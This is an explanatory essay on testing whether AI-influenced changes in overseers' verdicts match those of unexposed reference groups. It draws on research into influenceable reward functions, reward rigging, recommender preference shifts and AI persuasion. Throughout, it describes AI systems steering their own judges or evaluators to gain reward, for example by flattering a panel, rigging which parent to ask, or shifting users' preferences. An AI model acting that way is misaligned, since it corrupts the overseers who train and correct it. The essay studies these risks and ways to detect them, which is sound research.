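# Whether reflection without AI reproduces the changes of verdict that overseers make under AI influence

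## The question, and why overseers are compared with people who had no AI

*Overseers* are people who judge what an AI system produces, and whose judgments help decide how developers train the system, whether they release it and what they let it do. For example, paid raters pick the better of two answers, and a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback turns their picks into a reward signal for the model. Specialists grade a finished system, and officials approve or reject a plan that an AI has drafted. Some overseers work with AI help because the material can be too long or too technical to judge unaided, and their opinions may change as they work. It is hard to tell from the change alone whether it is an improvement. One proposed test is whether similar people, with the same evidence and time but no AI, change their minds in the same way.

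Suppose an AI has drafted a housing policy, and a panel of overseers must judge whether it is acceptable. At first 30 per cent say yes. The overseers then spend two weeks discussing the draft with an AI, which answers their questions, offers arguments and chooses things for them to read. Afterwards 70 per cent say yes. Those two weeks are their *exposure*, meaning contact with an AI's arguments, advice or selection of information on the question they are judging. A *verdict change* is the difference between an overseer's judgment before and after exposure. The panel's net change is 40 percentage points, but individual verdicts may have changed in both directions. For example, 50 in every 100 overseers may have gone from no to yes while 10 went from yes to no.

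The change may have an innocent explanation. Perhaps the AI pointed to a clause that most of the panel had misread, or to figures from a city that had tried something similar. A verdict change that comes from reasons or facts that bear on the question is *genuine learning*. But perhaps the AI showed the panel only the favourable cases, wore them down, or was so pleasant that disagreeing felt rude. A verdict change with that kind of cause is *corruption*, whether or not anyone intended it. The same overseer may well undergo both, for example by learning a relevant fact one day and giving in to flattery on another.

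### What goes wrong when the AI shapes its own judges

The panel's approval is useful only if the panel approves good drafts more often than bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all drafts are good, and that before exposure the panel would approve 70 per cent of good drafts and 20 per cent of bad ones. An approved draft then has a 78 per cent chance of being good. If two weeks with a persuasive AI raise those rates to 90 and 85 per cent, the gap between them narrows, whereas genuine learning would have widened it. An approved draft now has a 51 per cent chance of being good, barely better than a draft picked at random.

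The problem gets worse if the developer also trains the AI on these approvals, because the AI can then earn reward by changing the judges instead of improving the drafts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem as a series of decisions in which the AI's actions can change the person's preferences. Training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward influence that the person may not want. The paper also compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either tends to permit undesirable influence or is too risk-averse.

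An AI could do this damage without being hostile. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and human judgment about values may also be reliable only in familiar situations. An AI that sincerely tries to find what people most want is in effect searching for the options and arguments they respond to most strongly, and some of these may appeal to a weakness in their judgment. If asked for help with a moral question, it could produce an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. It could also give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt.

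Deliberate manipulation is a separate problem. Some AI systems may have aims of their own, or serve owners who gain when other people's values shift. Manipulation is comparatively easy to train for because success is easy to measure, by checking whether the target now holds the desired view. Defending against it is harder because a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has an equally simple measure for that. Cutting off all outside contact would keep the manipulator out, but it would also end most of the conversation through which people improve their views.

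The fragility of human judgment is open to dispute. People can reason explicitly when an intuition seems wrong, and explicit reasoning has worked in circumstances very different from those in which humans evolved. This gives some protection against a glib argument, but less against a system that can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that work. For the housing panel, this means that checking the AI's intentions guards only against deliberate manipulation, and an honest, well-meaning AI could still make the 70 per cent figure worthless.

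### Why asking the overseers does not settle it

The evidence suggests that overseers may not reliably report whether or how the AI changed their minds, although asking them would be the easiest check.

In *Awareness of opinion change*, Himmelroos and Christensen (2024) examined two Finnish mini-publics, where citizens discuss an issue with a moderator and prepared information. In 2006, 135 people spent a day discussing whether to build another nuclear power plant, and in 2012, 207 people spent two days discussing immigration. Participants answered the same policy questions before and after, eight on nuclear power and 14 on immigration, and also said whether their position had changed. About a fifth in each gathering said it had. Himmelroos and Christensen then correlated these reports with the changes in the answers, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlations were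 0.07 and 0.19 for movement towards one side or the other, and 0.19 and 0.24 for switching sides on particular questions, though that 0.19 disappeared under a rank-based calculation. People who had become more extreme were, if anything, less likely to report a change (−0.32 and −0.20).

Conditions favoured self-knowledge, since the groups had trained moderators and the whole event was devoted to reconsidering one's views. Awareness was no better in groups that had to write a joint statement than in groups that took a secret ballot, and no better in politically mixed groups than in like-minded ones. Part of the negative correlation could come from the question's wording, though, because someone who arrives mildly in favour and leaves strongly in favour may reasonably answer that their position has not changed.

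The housing panel has a record of its verdicts, so nobody there needs to remember changing from no to yes. The record doesn't give the cause of the change, and people are bad at identifying that too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people for a rating task of the kind developers use in training, in which they read two AI answers, chose the better one and explained their choice. Four times per person, the page that asked for the explanation showed the rejected answer as if the person had chosen it. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, this participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

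But some explanations still fitted the answer the person had actually chosen, others were too vague to fit either, and 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Wu argues that unreported awareness makes no difference to training, because the wrong label still goes into the data. It would matter to an interviewer, who might draw out a suspicion that a rating form does not. Raters of unfamiliar text also have little invested in their choices, whereas in earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people caught between a third and a half of the swaps. Even so, a fluent and confident explanation is weak evidence that the stated reasons produced the verdict.

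People also seem to miss influence that comes from an AI. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about contested issues, some of them with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that writers who used the tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, yet about three-quarters of them called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people right after they had written with a similar tool, and replayed each session on screen to help them remember it. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, but many had started from the tool's ideas before working out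 their own.

Warning overseers about the risk may not protect them. According to a column in The Transmitter, the attitudes of writers in the autocomplete experiments still shifted when the researchers warned them beforehand, and debriefing them afterwards did not undo the shift.

### The comparison, step by step

If overseers cannot say what changed their verdict, an outsider can still ask what they would have decided without the AI. In the housing case, the test would work as follows.

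1. Recruit twice as many people as the panel needs and split them by lot. One half will work with the AI. The other half is the *reference group*: comparable people who reflect on the same question without exposure.
2. Record everyone's verdict on the draft before any discussion.
3. Give both halves the same evidence and the same two weeks. What the reference group does in that time is *matched reflection*.
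4. Record the verdicts again, work out the change in each half, and subtract the reference group's change from the exposed group's.

E₀ and E₁ are the shares of exposed overseers who approve before and after, and R₀ and R₁ are the same shares in the reference group. The quantity of interest is (E₁ − E₀) − (R₁ − R₀). Suppose approval among exposed overseers rises from 30 to 70 per cent. If the reference group also starts at 30 per cent and reaches 65, the AI's presence accounts for about 5 of the 40 points. If the reference group only reaches 35, the AI's presence accounts for about 35 points, and the reason should be investigated.

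*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to people's preferences in general. It compares the preferences expected under a given AI policy with those expected under a baseline policy, then caps both the total divergence over a period and the size of any single shift. The paper leaves the choice of baseline partly to cultural and developmental context, which leaves a lot open.

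Subtracting averages can also miss an effect. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI-written critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages differ by only half a point, while the range is one point in the first group and five in the second. With four raters, one paper and unmatched groups, the trial proves nothing about AI critiques in general. But if a real panel showed the same pattern, an overseer who looked only at the average would miss the narrower range.

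Even a large difference between the groups has to be interpreted in light of three quantities. The *baseline divergence* is how far apart two reference groups end up when neither has had contact with an AI. Part of it comes from *path dependence*, which means that where reflection ends depends on where it starts, the order in which people receive information, or who they reflect with. The *discovery rate* is the chance that a reference group finds, within the allotted time, the sound consideration that moved the exposed overseers. If the AI spotted a real flaw in the panel's reasoning that unaided people would find one time in ten, the groups will usually differ even though nothing has gone wrong. Finally, whoever runs the test must choose a *tolerance margin*, the largest difference between exposed and reference verdicts that they will accept without concern.

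Comparing the overseers with their own earlier judgments would be far easier than using a reference group, but it assumes that R₁ equals R₀, meaning that two weeks of unaided thought would have changed nobody's mind. All 40 points of change then look suspicious, including any that came from reading the annexes. The comparison can also miss the AI's influence. Suppose the draft has a merit that most people come to see after a week, and the AI talks the panel out of seeing it. The exposed group stays at 30 per cent while the reference group climbs to 60. A before-and-after comparison would show no change, even though the AI's influence made a difference of 30 points.

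### Other marks of bad influence

There are two main alternatives to matched reflection as a way of telling bad changes from good ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, judges influence by its process, and calls it manipulative when it deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study of 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models, treats a value judgment as bad when it is inauthentic to the person's own values, and later regret as one sign of this.

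Neither criterion needs a reference group, which is an advantage. However, the word "deliberately" in the DeepMind definition excludes a well-meaning AI that corrupts by accident. The regret criterion may miss cases too, because an overseer whose judgment has gone wrong may wholeheartedly endorse the result. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had visibly adopted distorted beliefs went on believing them, and that such conversations scored above average in a separate set of user ratings.

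There is no known published example of an AI developer running the matched comparison on its own overseers, though a company could do so privately. The closest experiments, including DeliberationBench and those of Akbulut and colleagues, concern the opinions of ordinary participants rather than the verdicts of people who oversee an AI.

People who take the comparison seriously disagree about what it measures. Some think it is the right standard, because a sound change of mind is one that the overseers would have reached without the AI. Sceptics think that careful reflection can lead to different verdicts, so the reference group's verdict is just one of several that careful people might have reached. Others worry more that an AI may find sound reasons that no unaided group would have found, in which case the test would penalise overseers for the most valuable things they learned from it.

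## The view that a sound change of mind is one that would have happened without the AI

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, separates deliberation from competition. Deliberation means thinking about what we want, learning about the world, settling disagreements and finding better ways to do these things. Competition means making money, running campaigns and advertisements, and fighting wars. It rewards people for adopting beliefs that help them win, which may differ from those they would hold after careful thought. Christiano expects AI to speed up competition, and he wants to keep competition from determining what people end up valuing.

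The same concern applies to the housing panel. Suppose the company that built the AI earns more if the panel approves the draft. If the verdict depends on how persuasive the AI is, commercial competition has settled a question about housing. Christiano makes a similar point about AI in general, that the answer to what people really want should not depend on which values are easiest to give an AI. When comparable people reach a verdict without AI, no company's skill at building persuasive AI can have affected it.

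Christiano proposes to *decouple* thinking from competition. Each person's AI would earn money and provide protection on that person's behalf, while the person thinks and talks at an ordinary human pace. People could in principle stop competing until they had finished thinking, but they would have to halt wars and any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. Christiano trusts the human pace because the kinds of moral change people know best came from many people thinking and talking, gradually adjusting their norms and raising new generations. Rapid change under the influence of a very capable AI has no such track record.

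Conversation is hard to classify as either deliberation or competition, because people both learn from it and compete through it. Christiano suggests that groups who distrust each other might deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, and he expects the process to be messy. A reference group is a small version of that separation, since its members talk to each other but not to the AI.

This view assumes that people deliberate reasonably well when left alone. Christiano admits that competition has been a useful check, because communities with bad habits of thought tend to lose out to communities with better ones. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has debated these questions with him, suspects that deliberation progressed as far as it did only because of competitive pressure, and that without it standards of reasoning may drift as fashions do. Dai thinks bad deliberation could easily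 destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses about 20 per cent, and attributes half of that to mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. Neither figure is based on data, and Dai grants that he has no direct evidence of permanent decline. If he is right, a verdict that matches unaided reflection could still easily be wrong.

### What a predictable push does to a verdict

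Christiano also has a simple model of how persuasion affects a judgment. X is the judgment that people would reach after ideal deliberation, and X′ is the judgment they reach in a real society. A trustworthy AI tries to act on X but cannot observe it, so it observes X′ and uses it to form an estimate of X, called X″. An attacker who wants to change what the AI does sends people a message, M, hoping to change X′ and therefore X″.

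For the housing panel, X is whether ideal deliberation would approve the draft, and X′ is the panel's verdict. X″ is the trustworthy AI's estimate of the chance that the draft deserves approval. M comes from someone else, such as a company that wants the draft approved.

Christiano assumes that the trustworthy AI knows everything the attacker knows. It follows that the attacker cannot push X″ in a direction the attacker can predict. X″ is the AI's expectation of X once it has seen the verdict and knows that the attacker sent M. The attacker chose M using only knowledge that the AI shares, so the choice tells the AI nothing new about X. A rational estimate also cannot be expected to rise or fall: averaged over the verdicts the panel might give, the estimate after the verdict must equal the estimate before it. If K is the shared knowledge, then

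E[X″ | K, M] = E[X | K, M] = E[X | K].

M does not appear in the last expression, so the attacker can change what the panel says but not the AI's average conclusion from it.

Christiano also concludes that a message that moves X′ in a predictable direction makes X′ less informative about X. In the earlier housing example, half of all drafts were good, and the panel approved 70 per cent of good ones and 20 per cent of bad ones. Suppose M turns half of the panel's rejections into approvals, whatever the quality of the draft. The panel would then approve 85 per cent of good drafts and 60 per cent of bad ones.

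| | Chance that the panel says yes | AI's estimate after a yes | AI's estimate after a no | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without M | 45% | 78% | 27% | 50% |
| With M | 72.5% | 59% | 27% | 50% |

The average estimate stays at 50 per cent, as the derivation requires. But a yes is now much weaker evidence of the draft's quality, because some yeses come from the message and the AI cannot tell which ones.

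This depends on M working equally well for good and bad drafts. A message that points out a misread clause may also move verdicts in a direction its sender can predict, but it helps the panel separate good drafts from bad, so X′ becomes more informative. A push of known and constant size on a numerical rating also does no harm, because the AI can subtract it. So to prove corruption, someone has to show that the change in verdicts had nothing to do with the draft's quality, not just that it was predictable. A reference group can help, because its members read the same clause and may notice the misreading themselves, while nothing in their discussion corresponds to the AI's charm.

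Christiano lists other complications. Nobody has defined the ideal process behind X. A well-designed AI would defer to people's decisions in ways that go beyond treating them as evidence. An attacker may also know things about other people that the trustworthy AI does not, which would violate the assumption of shared knowledge.

### An AI that cannot steer its own reward

In Christiano's model, people's judgment is evidence about something else. In AI training, people's judgment often determines the reward, which gives the AI a motive to influence that judgment. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out what it would take to remove that motive. The paper considers an agent that learns its *reward function*, the rule that scores outcomes, while acting to get a high score.

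They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function is a fact about the world, and the agent's experience only provides evidence about that fact. If μ is a possible environment, h is the full history of the agent's actions and observations, and R is a reward function, this means that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

The history matters only as evidence about μ, just as a thermometer reading changes beliefs about the temperature without changing the temperature itself.

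A learning process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the expected final reward function is the same for every policy the agent could follow. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the converse holds in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough.

Their running example is a child who cannot decide between banking and medicine, and who asks one parent. Whatever that parent answers becomes the child's goal. Banking is the easier goal and brings 10 points, while medicine brings 1. What the child can get away with depends on what the parents would say:

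- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. The child learns the same fact from either of them.
- If the mother would certainly say banker and the father would certainly say doctor, the process is riggable. The child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child has an even chance of becoming a banker whichever parent it asks. But when the parents would disagree, the choice of parent still settles the outcome.

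An agent can still influence an unriggable process, as an example from chess shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to reverse the reward, so that it earns the point if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will reverse the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning. An AI could similarly reverse every verdict on a panel of 50 supporters and 50 opponents. Approval would stay at 50 per cent, so a comparison of averages would again miss the influence.

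An agent can deliberately accept losses when a process is riggable. Suppose the mother would certainly say banker and the father would certainly say doctor, and the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is better than 1 as a doctor. Similarly, an AI might accept a result that is worse by every standard its overseers could hold, if that means being judged by an easier standard.

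Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. A new agent told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what the envelope says, because it cannot change the past. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will say in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. The solution is to refer to the reward that people would have written in an hour if they had not turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is not evidence of what people would have written.

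In the formal version, a fixed default policy replaces "not turned on". For each possible environment, the designer works out which histories the default policy would produce and which reward functions would follow from them. The result depends only on the environment and the default policy, so nothing the agent does can change it.

In the housing case, nobody can observe the verdict that the panel would have reached after two weeks without the AI, but the reference group's verdict provides an estimate. Matched reflection could therefore help prevent problems as well as diagnose them afterwards. If a developer rewards an AI according to the verdict of a reference group it has no contact with, the AI gains nothing by flattering the exposed panel.

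A small simulation shows the losses that influence can cause. An agent moves around a four-by-three grid and loses 0.1 points with each move. Money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and each is equally likely to say banker or doctor. A standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. A counterfactual agent has a default policy of walking to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say.

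The standard agent learns to ask the father because he is nearer. It earns 5.2 points on average by its own measure but only 2.45 by the mother's, because half the time the parents disagree and it goes for the wrong object. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip and earns 5.0.

The gap is just as clear in a version where both parents would certainly say doctor. The standard agent avoids asking either parent, which leaves it officially undecided, and takes the money. It expects 4.9 points but actually earns −0.1. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

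The mother's answer counts as correct only because the researchers chose a default policy that leads to her, so these results do not show that she is right. If they had chosen one that leads to the father, the standard agent's 5.2 points would have been real. The simulation therefore measures how much is lost by departing from a baseline that someone has already picked. For the housing panel, a similar choice might be between two reading lists that would lead the reference group to different verdicts.

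Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are demanding. If people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so developers have to settle much in advance. That is awkward for oversight, because overseers are useful partly because they can revise their standards as they learn.

### Natural change as a yardstick

A milder version of this view treats a departure from the no-AI course as a reason to look more closely. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* for systems that choose what people see online. They specify some *safe shifts*, changes of preference they trust not to be particularly harmful, instead of trying to define a bad change. If a system causes changes that differ greatly from these, they flag it for more investigation.

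The simplest safe shift is no shift at all, but that standard has the same weakness as comparing overseers with their own earlier judgments. Carroll and colleagues therefore add *natural preference shifts*. Ideally, these are the changes people would undergo if they had access to all content, could take it all in and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can observe such people, so the researchers use a recommender that picks items at random as a stand-in for having no recommender. They then compare how well the items a user chooses suit the preferences the user developed with the real system and the preferences the user would have developed naturally. A large gap means the items mainly suit preferences the system helped to create.

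The researchers tested this on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe real people's preferences. One recommender, trained with reinforcement learning to maximize long-run engagement, chose items that scored 7.49 by users' current preferences but −1.09 by their natural ones. Another, which was also rewarded for suiting users' initial and natural preferences, scored 5.28 by current preferences and 4.57 by natural ones. The pattern held when the researchers trained the recommenders on a model of users learned from past behaviour. A developer might therefore be able to predict unaided change without running a live comparison every time.

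The test favoured the method, because the researchers designed the simulated world so that a recommender could gain by shifting preferences, and they had trained the second recommender to improve some of the measures on which it did well. They also acknowledge that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the method will penalize some harmless systems. Random recommendations are only a rough stand-in for having no recommender, since people might develop differently with a library or a newspaper.

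### Influence as any departure from the course without AI

Carroll and several of the same colleagues later gave the idea an exact definition in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They imagine an *inaction policy*, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The *natural reward evolution* is the set of ways a person's preferences might develop under that policy, together with the probability of each. An AI influences the person if it changes those probabilities at all:

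P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | the AI's policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction),

where θ₀, θ₁ and so on are the states of mind from which the person judges things at successive times. The definition makes no distinction between good and bad influence, so successful teaching can count just as brainwashing does.

The paper's example of Bob shows why a baseline is attractive. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. An AI that maximizes his satisfaction from moment to moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. An AI that serves his initial preferences will not show him any. But if Bob starts out as a believer, an AI following the same rule will keep him believing, even if he later begins to have doubts.

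In a simple class of cases with two possible states of mind, an AI that maximizes satisfaction over a long enough period will provably change the person if the changed person is easier to satisfy on average. A shorter planning period can remove that incentive, but it is not a reliable fix because it can also hide the long-term harm of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later.

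Three of the eight objectives in the paper use what would have happened without the AI as their baseline. *Natural shifts reward* scores the AI by the preferences that the person would have had without it. This allows for ordinary growth but does not allow for the AI helping people to improve beyond it, which matters a great deal if AI can find sound reasons that people would not find alone. It also fails to prevent harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his ambition pushes him to become one, and he is unhappy from then on.

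*Constrained real-time reward* lets the AI satisfy the person from moment to moment, as long as the person's reward function evolves exactly as it would have without the AI. In most of the paper's examples, this makes doing nothing the only optimal policy.

*ParetoUD*, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability, does allow influence. An AI's policy passes if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. The AI must then choose a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on in some states of mind without being rated lower in others. This is still very cautious. Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer disagree about conspiracy theories, so only inaction passes. On the housing panel, the AI could take an action that might change people's minds only if they would welcome that action both before and after the change.

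These objections are serious if an AI must stay close to the no-AI course. They matter less if a departure only prompts an investigation, because the AI can then go beyond that course as long as someone checks how it did so.

This check cannot be done mathematically. The paper points out that the same numbers in Bob's case would fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. For example, the AI might introduce him to a kind of music that he dislikes at first and then loves. The departure from the baseline would be the same size, so an investigator would have to look at what the AI did and why Bob changed. The paper also accepts that inaction can be hard to define in practice, but argues that this is a reason for more caution about influence.

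Some recent work loosens these requirements. *Constructive Alignment* points out that inaction passes the ParetoUD test by construction, so in real situations the test would often recommend doing nothing. The paper treats influence as natural and expected, and proposes constraints on it, each with its own tolerance. One limits conflict between layers of a person's preferences, such as a passing want and a lasting commitment. Another limits how much the person would regret the whole course of events once it is over.

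This last test, like others based on regret, would miss Bob the believer, who has no complaints. The proposal therefore still depends on its separate cap on preference change, and that cap requires a baseline. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that alignment methods aimed at a fixed set of values or a user's current preferences miss changes in people and in society, which is a reason not to use what people think now as the baseline. DeliberationBench comes closest to putting the view into practice, by comparing opinion changes produced by AI with those produced by human deliberation.

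### Whether a filter would take over moral progress

An AI that flags unusual changes of mind may alter how people think and talk. Dai raised this problem with Christiano by imagining an attack in which someone tells an AI to talk with Christiano in their name until he adopts an ideology and starts spreading it to his friends. Each message looks like ordinary conversation, and Dai asked how Christiano's own AI could recognize the attack.

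As one possible answer, Dai suggested that the defending AI could keep a model of what an uncompromised Dai might naturally say, and flag anything that did not fit. Because people also change their minds for good reasons, the model would have to predict how Dai's views would develop without interference. This would amount to a permanent, automatic version of the comparison with natural preference shifts.

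Dai thought this would go badly. If he reached an unexpected conclusion and wanted to discuss it, his own AI might warn him that Christiano's AI would become suspicious and might block him, which would give him a reason to keep quiet. Moral progress would depend more on what the filters expected and let through than on what people thought. A bad filter could also be very hard to replace, because people who proposed a better one might look like attackers trying to weaken it.

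*Risks from AI persuasion* is more hopeful about filters. It proposes that people use AI to separate manipulative from informative content, and that they adopt these tools before persuasive AI becomes widespread. Otherwise, whoever controls the persuasive systems may be able to take over the filters too. But it warns that even careful efforts to make AI truthful may lock in people's existing biases and assumptions.

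Christiano replied that the AI he had in mind would look at a message's likely effects rather than try to work out whether its sender was compromised. He argued that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If an attacker's AI generates many messages and picks the most misleading, an equally capable defending AI can predict that the message will mislead. It can then explain the error, or help the person deal with a threat.

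This works less well if the message is a philosophical argument with a flaw that neither the person nor the defending AI can find, which is the case that worried Dai. A comment published with *Risks from AI persuasion* explains that philosophy is especially vulnerable because trainers have little idea what would make a philosophical argument correct, but can still easily ask people whether it persuaded them, as in any other field.

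Christiano answered that the attack would leave a pattern. If the attacker's AI drafts several things that a normal person might say and always sends the one that most favours a particular conclusion, no single message looks suspicious. After several such messages, though, the defending AI would notice that the errors kept pushing in the same direction, and could treat later messages of that kind as harmful.

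He conceded that this is close to the filter Dai had described, although he thought the defending AI could often judge a message by what was wrong with it. He also conceded that the defending AI might confuse an attack with a question on which honest thought leads to the same conclusion, because it never sees the drafts the attacker rejected. He expected this to happen only when the right answer depends on things that other people know but the person and their AI do not.

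Dai conceded less about filters. His objection does not rule out that an accurate enough model might work, but he saw serious difficulties in building one and knew of nobody who was trying. Elsewhere in their discussions, he allowed that people might not need a full theory of philosophical reasoning if they could define manipulation, agree on good standards of reasoning and get many others to adopt them.

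Matched reflection avoids part of Dai's objection because it relies on people actually thinking about the question rather than on a model's prediction of what they would think. If they reach a surprising conclusion, the standard changes with them. The reference group also provides a set of conversations in which no AI chose the messages for their effect, which Christiano's defending AI lacks. If the group moves towards the same conclusion as the exposed overseers, that conclusion may well be where honest thought leads.

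Some of the objection remains, however. Overseers who expect an investigation whenever they reach an unusual verdict have a reason to keep such verdicts to themselves. If a developer decides that reference groups are too slow or expensive and uses a model to predict what they would say, the result is very close to the filter Dai warned about.

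## The view that reflection without AI has no single destination

Sceptics of matched reflection think that careful people can reach different verdicts without making a mistake. If so, a mismatch between the panel's verdicts and the reference group's does not show that the AI corrupted anyone, and a match may be luck.

Suppose that each group gives one joint verdict on the draft, which would allow taller blocks near stations. Of every 100 groups that deliberate without AI, 40 approve the draft because it should bring rents down, 40 reject it because it would push out existing tenants, and 20 approve it with amendments. They have all read the same evidence correctly but weigh it differently. The chance that two such groups agree is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2², or 36 per cent. If an AI talks every exposed panel into approving the draft without amendments, those panels will match a reference group 40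 per cent of the time. A test that compares each panel with only one reference group would therefore pass manipulated panels slightly more often than unmanipulated ones.

Splitting people into two groups at random does not remove this problem. It makes the groups similar on average at the start, but it does not control who speaks first or which annex people read before they form a view.

### What a fully informed person would want

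Philosophers ran into this difficulty when trying to define what is good for a person. On *full-information accounts*, a person's good is roughly what that person would want if fully informed. For example, someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, does not really want what is in the glass. Matched reflection applies a modest version of this idea to the panel's verdict.

Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1988 David Velleman objected that there is more than one way to make a fact vivid. A person can take in the same fact through words, pictures or a story and may react differently to each, so the facts alone do not determine what an informed person would want. The housing panel could learn about overcrowding from a table of figures, from photographs, or from an hour in a flat where six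 people share two rooms. All three are accurate, and it is hard to say which is neutral.

The order of a person's experiences also affects where their reflection ends. A person may have to live a way of life for a while to appreciate it, and the first one they try changes them before they try the next. Someone who spends ten years in a monastery and then ten as a trader may rank the two lives differently than if they had lived them in reverse order. Erasing their memory of the first life would let them judge the second fairly, but they could then no longer compare the two.

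Connie Rosati developed another objection in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy to imagine, because eating one flavour does not change a person's tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is harder to imagine, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that no stable personality would remain to prefer one.

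Rosati also doubted that such an adviser would have any authority. The adviser needs empathy to understand how it hurts friends to hear their faults listed. But a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to copy an imaginary chocolate-lover who orders chocolate pie. Beaulieu (1997) defends full-information accounts against the related argument that they tie people to their current motives and so cannot handle questions about what kind of person to become. He replies that people's ideals for themselves are among their current motives.

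Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) concludes that such accounts are unworkable. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that the ideal adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to accounts on which the person knows everything. An account that required only what a person is capable of knowing might withstand them.

That helps matched reflection, since the reference group has two weeks and a box of annexes rather than infinite knowledge. But Velleman's objection still applies, because someone has to decide which annexes to include and in what form.

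### Which kind of reflection counts

A blow to the head or brainwashing can change what people value, but neither counts as reflection. On factual questions, people can tell good methods from bad ones by checking the results. For example, a good judge of the time gives answers that agree with the clock. But many philosophers think there is no such independent check for basic values. On their view, what is valuable for a person is whatever the right kind of reflection would lead that person to value, so nobody can identify the right kind by checking its results.

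Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Being fully informed seems to include having read the novel. She would call the change brainwashing before reading it, but insight afterwards.

Someone who is torn about egoism could know all the facts and still not know whether it is right, because she would have to decide how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong reaction to a particular case. She may be just as torn about how to reflect. Her answers may also depend on which books she has read recently, or even on the weather. And if her preferred method led her to give up something she cherished, she might reasonably blame the method.

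Using the method of reflection that the overseer would choose if she had reflected properly is circular, because it requires already knowing what counts as reflecting properly. The test is also far too easy to pass, since anyone able to brainwash her into egoism could probably make her approve of the brainwashing as well.

People who still favour idealized reflection reply that different methods may converge if people pursue them far enough, and that even a vague standard can be useful. Baldness has no exact threshold, yet some men are clearly bald. Similarly, a person's reflective selves may disagree on some questions while nearly all of them agree on others. Careful housing panels might split over the height of a building but all reject one without fire exits.

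### Reflective equilibrium and its simulations

Whether people who start with different judgments reach the same conclusions depends on how they reflect, and one method, *reflective equilibrium*, is definite enough to simulate. People begin with judgments they already accept and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other until the two fit together. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace the idea to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference. John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, the judgments can be general or about particular cases, and they differ from principles in being the views a person actually holds.

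Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. The model has a fixed list of sentences and a fixed set of logical links between them. An agent has commitments, C, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, T, which is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same list. The agent tries to maximize

Z = α₁ · account(C, T) + α₂ · systematicity(T) + α₃ · faithfulness(C, C₀).

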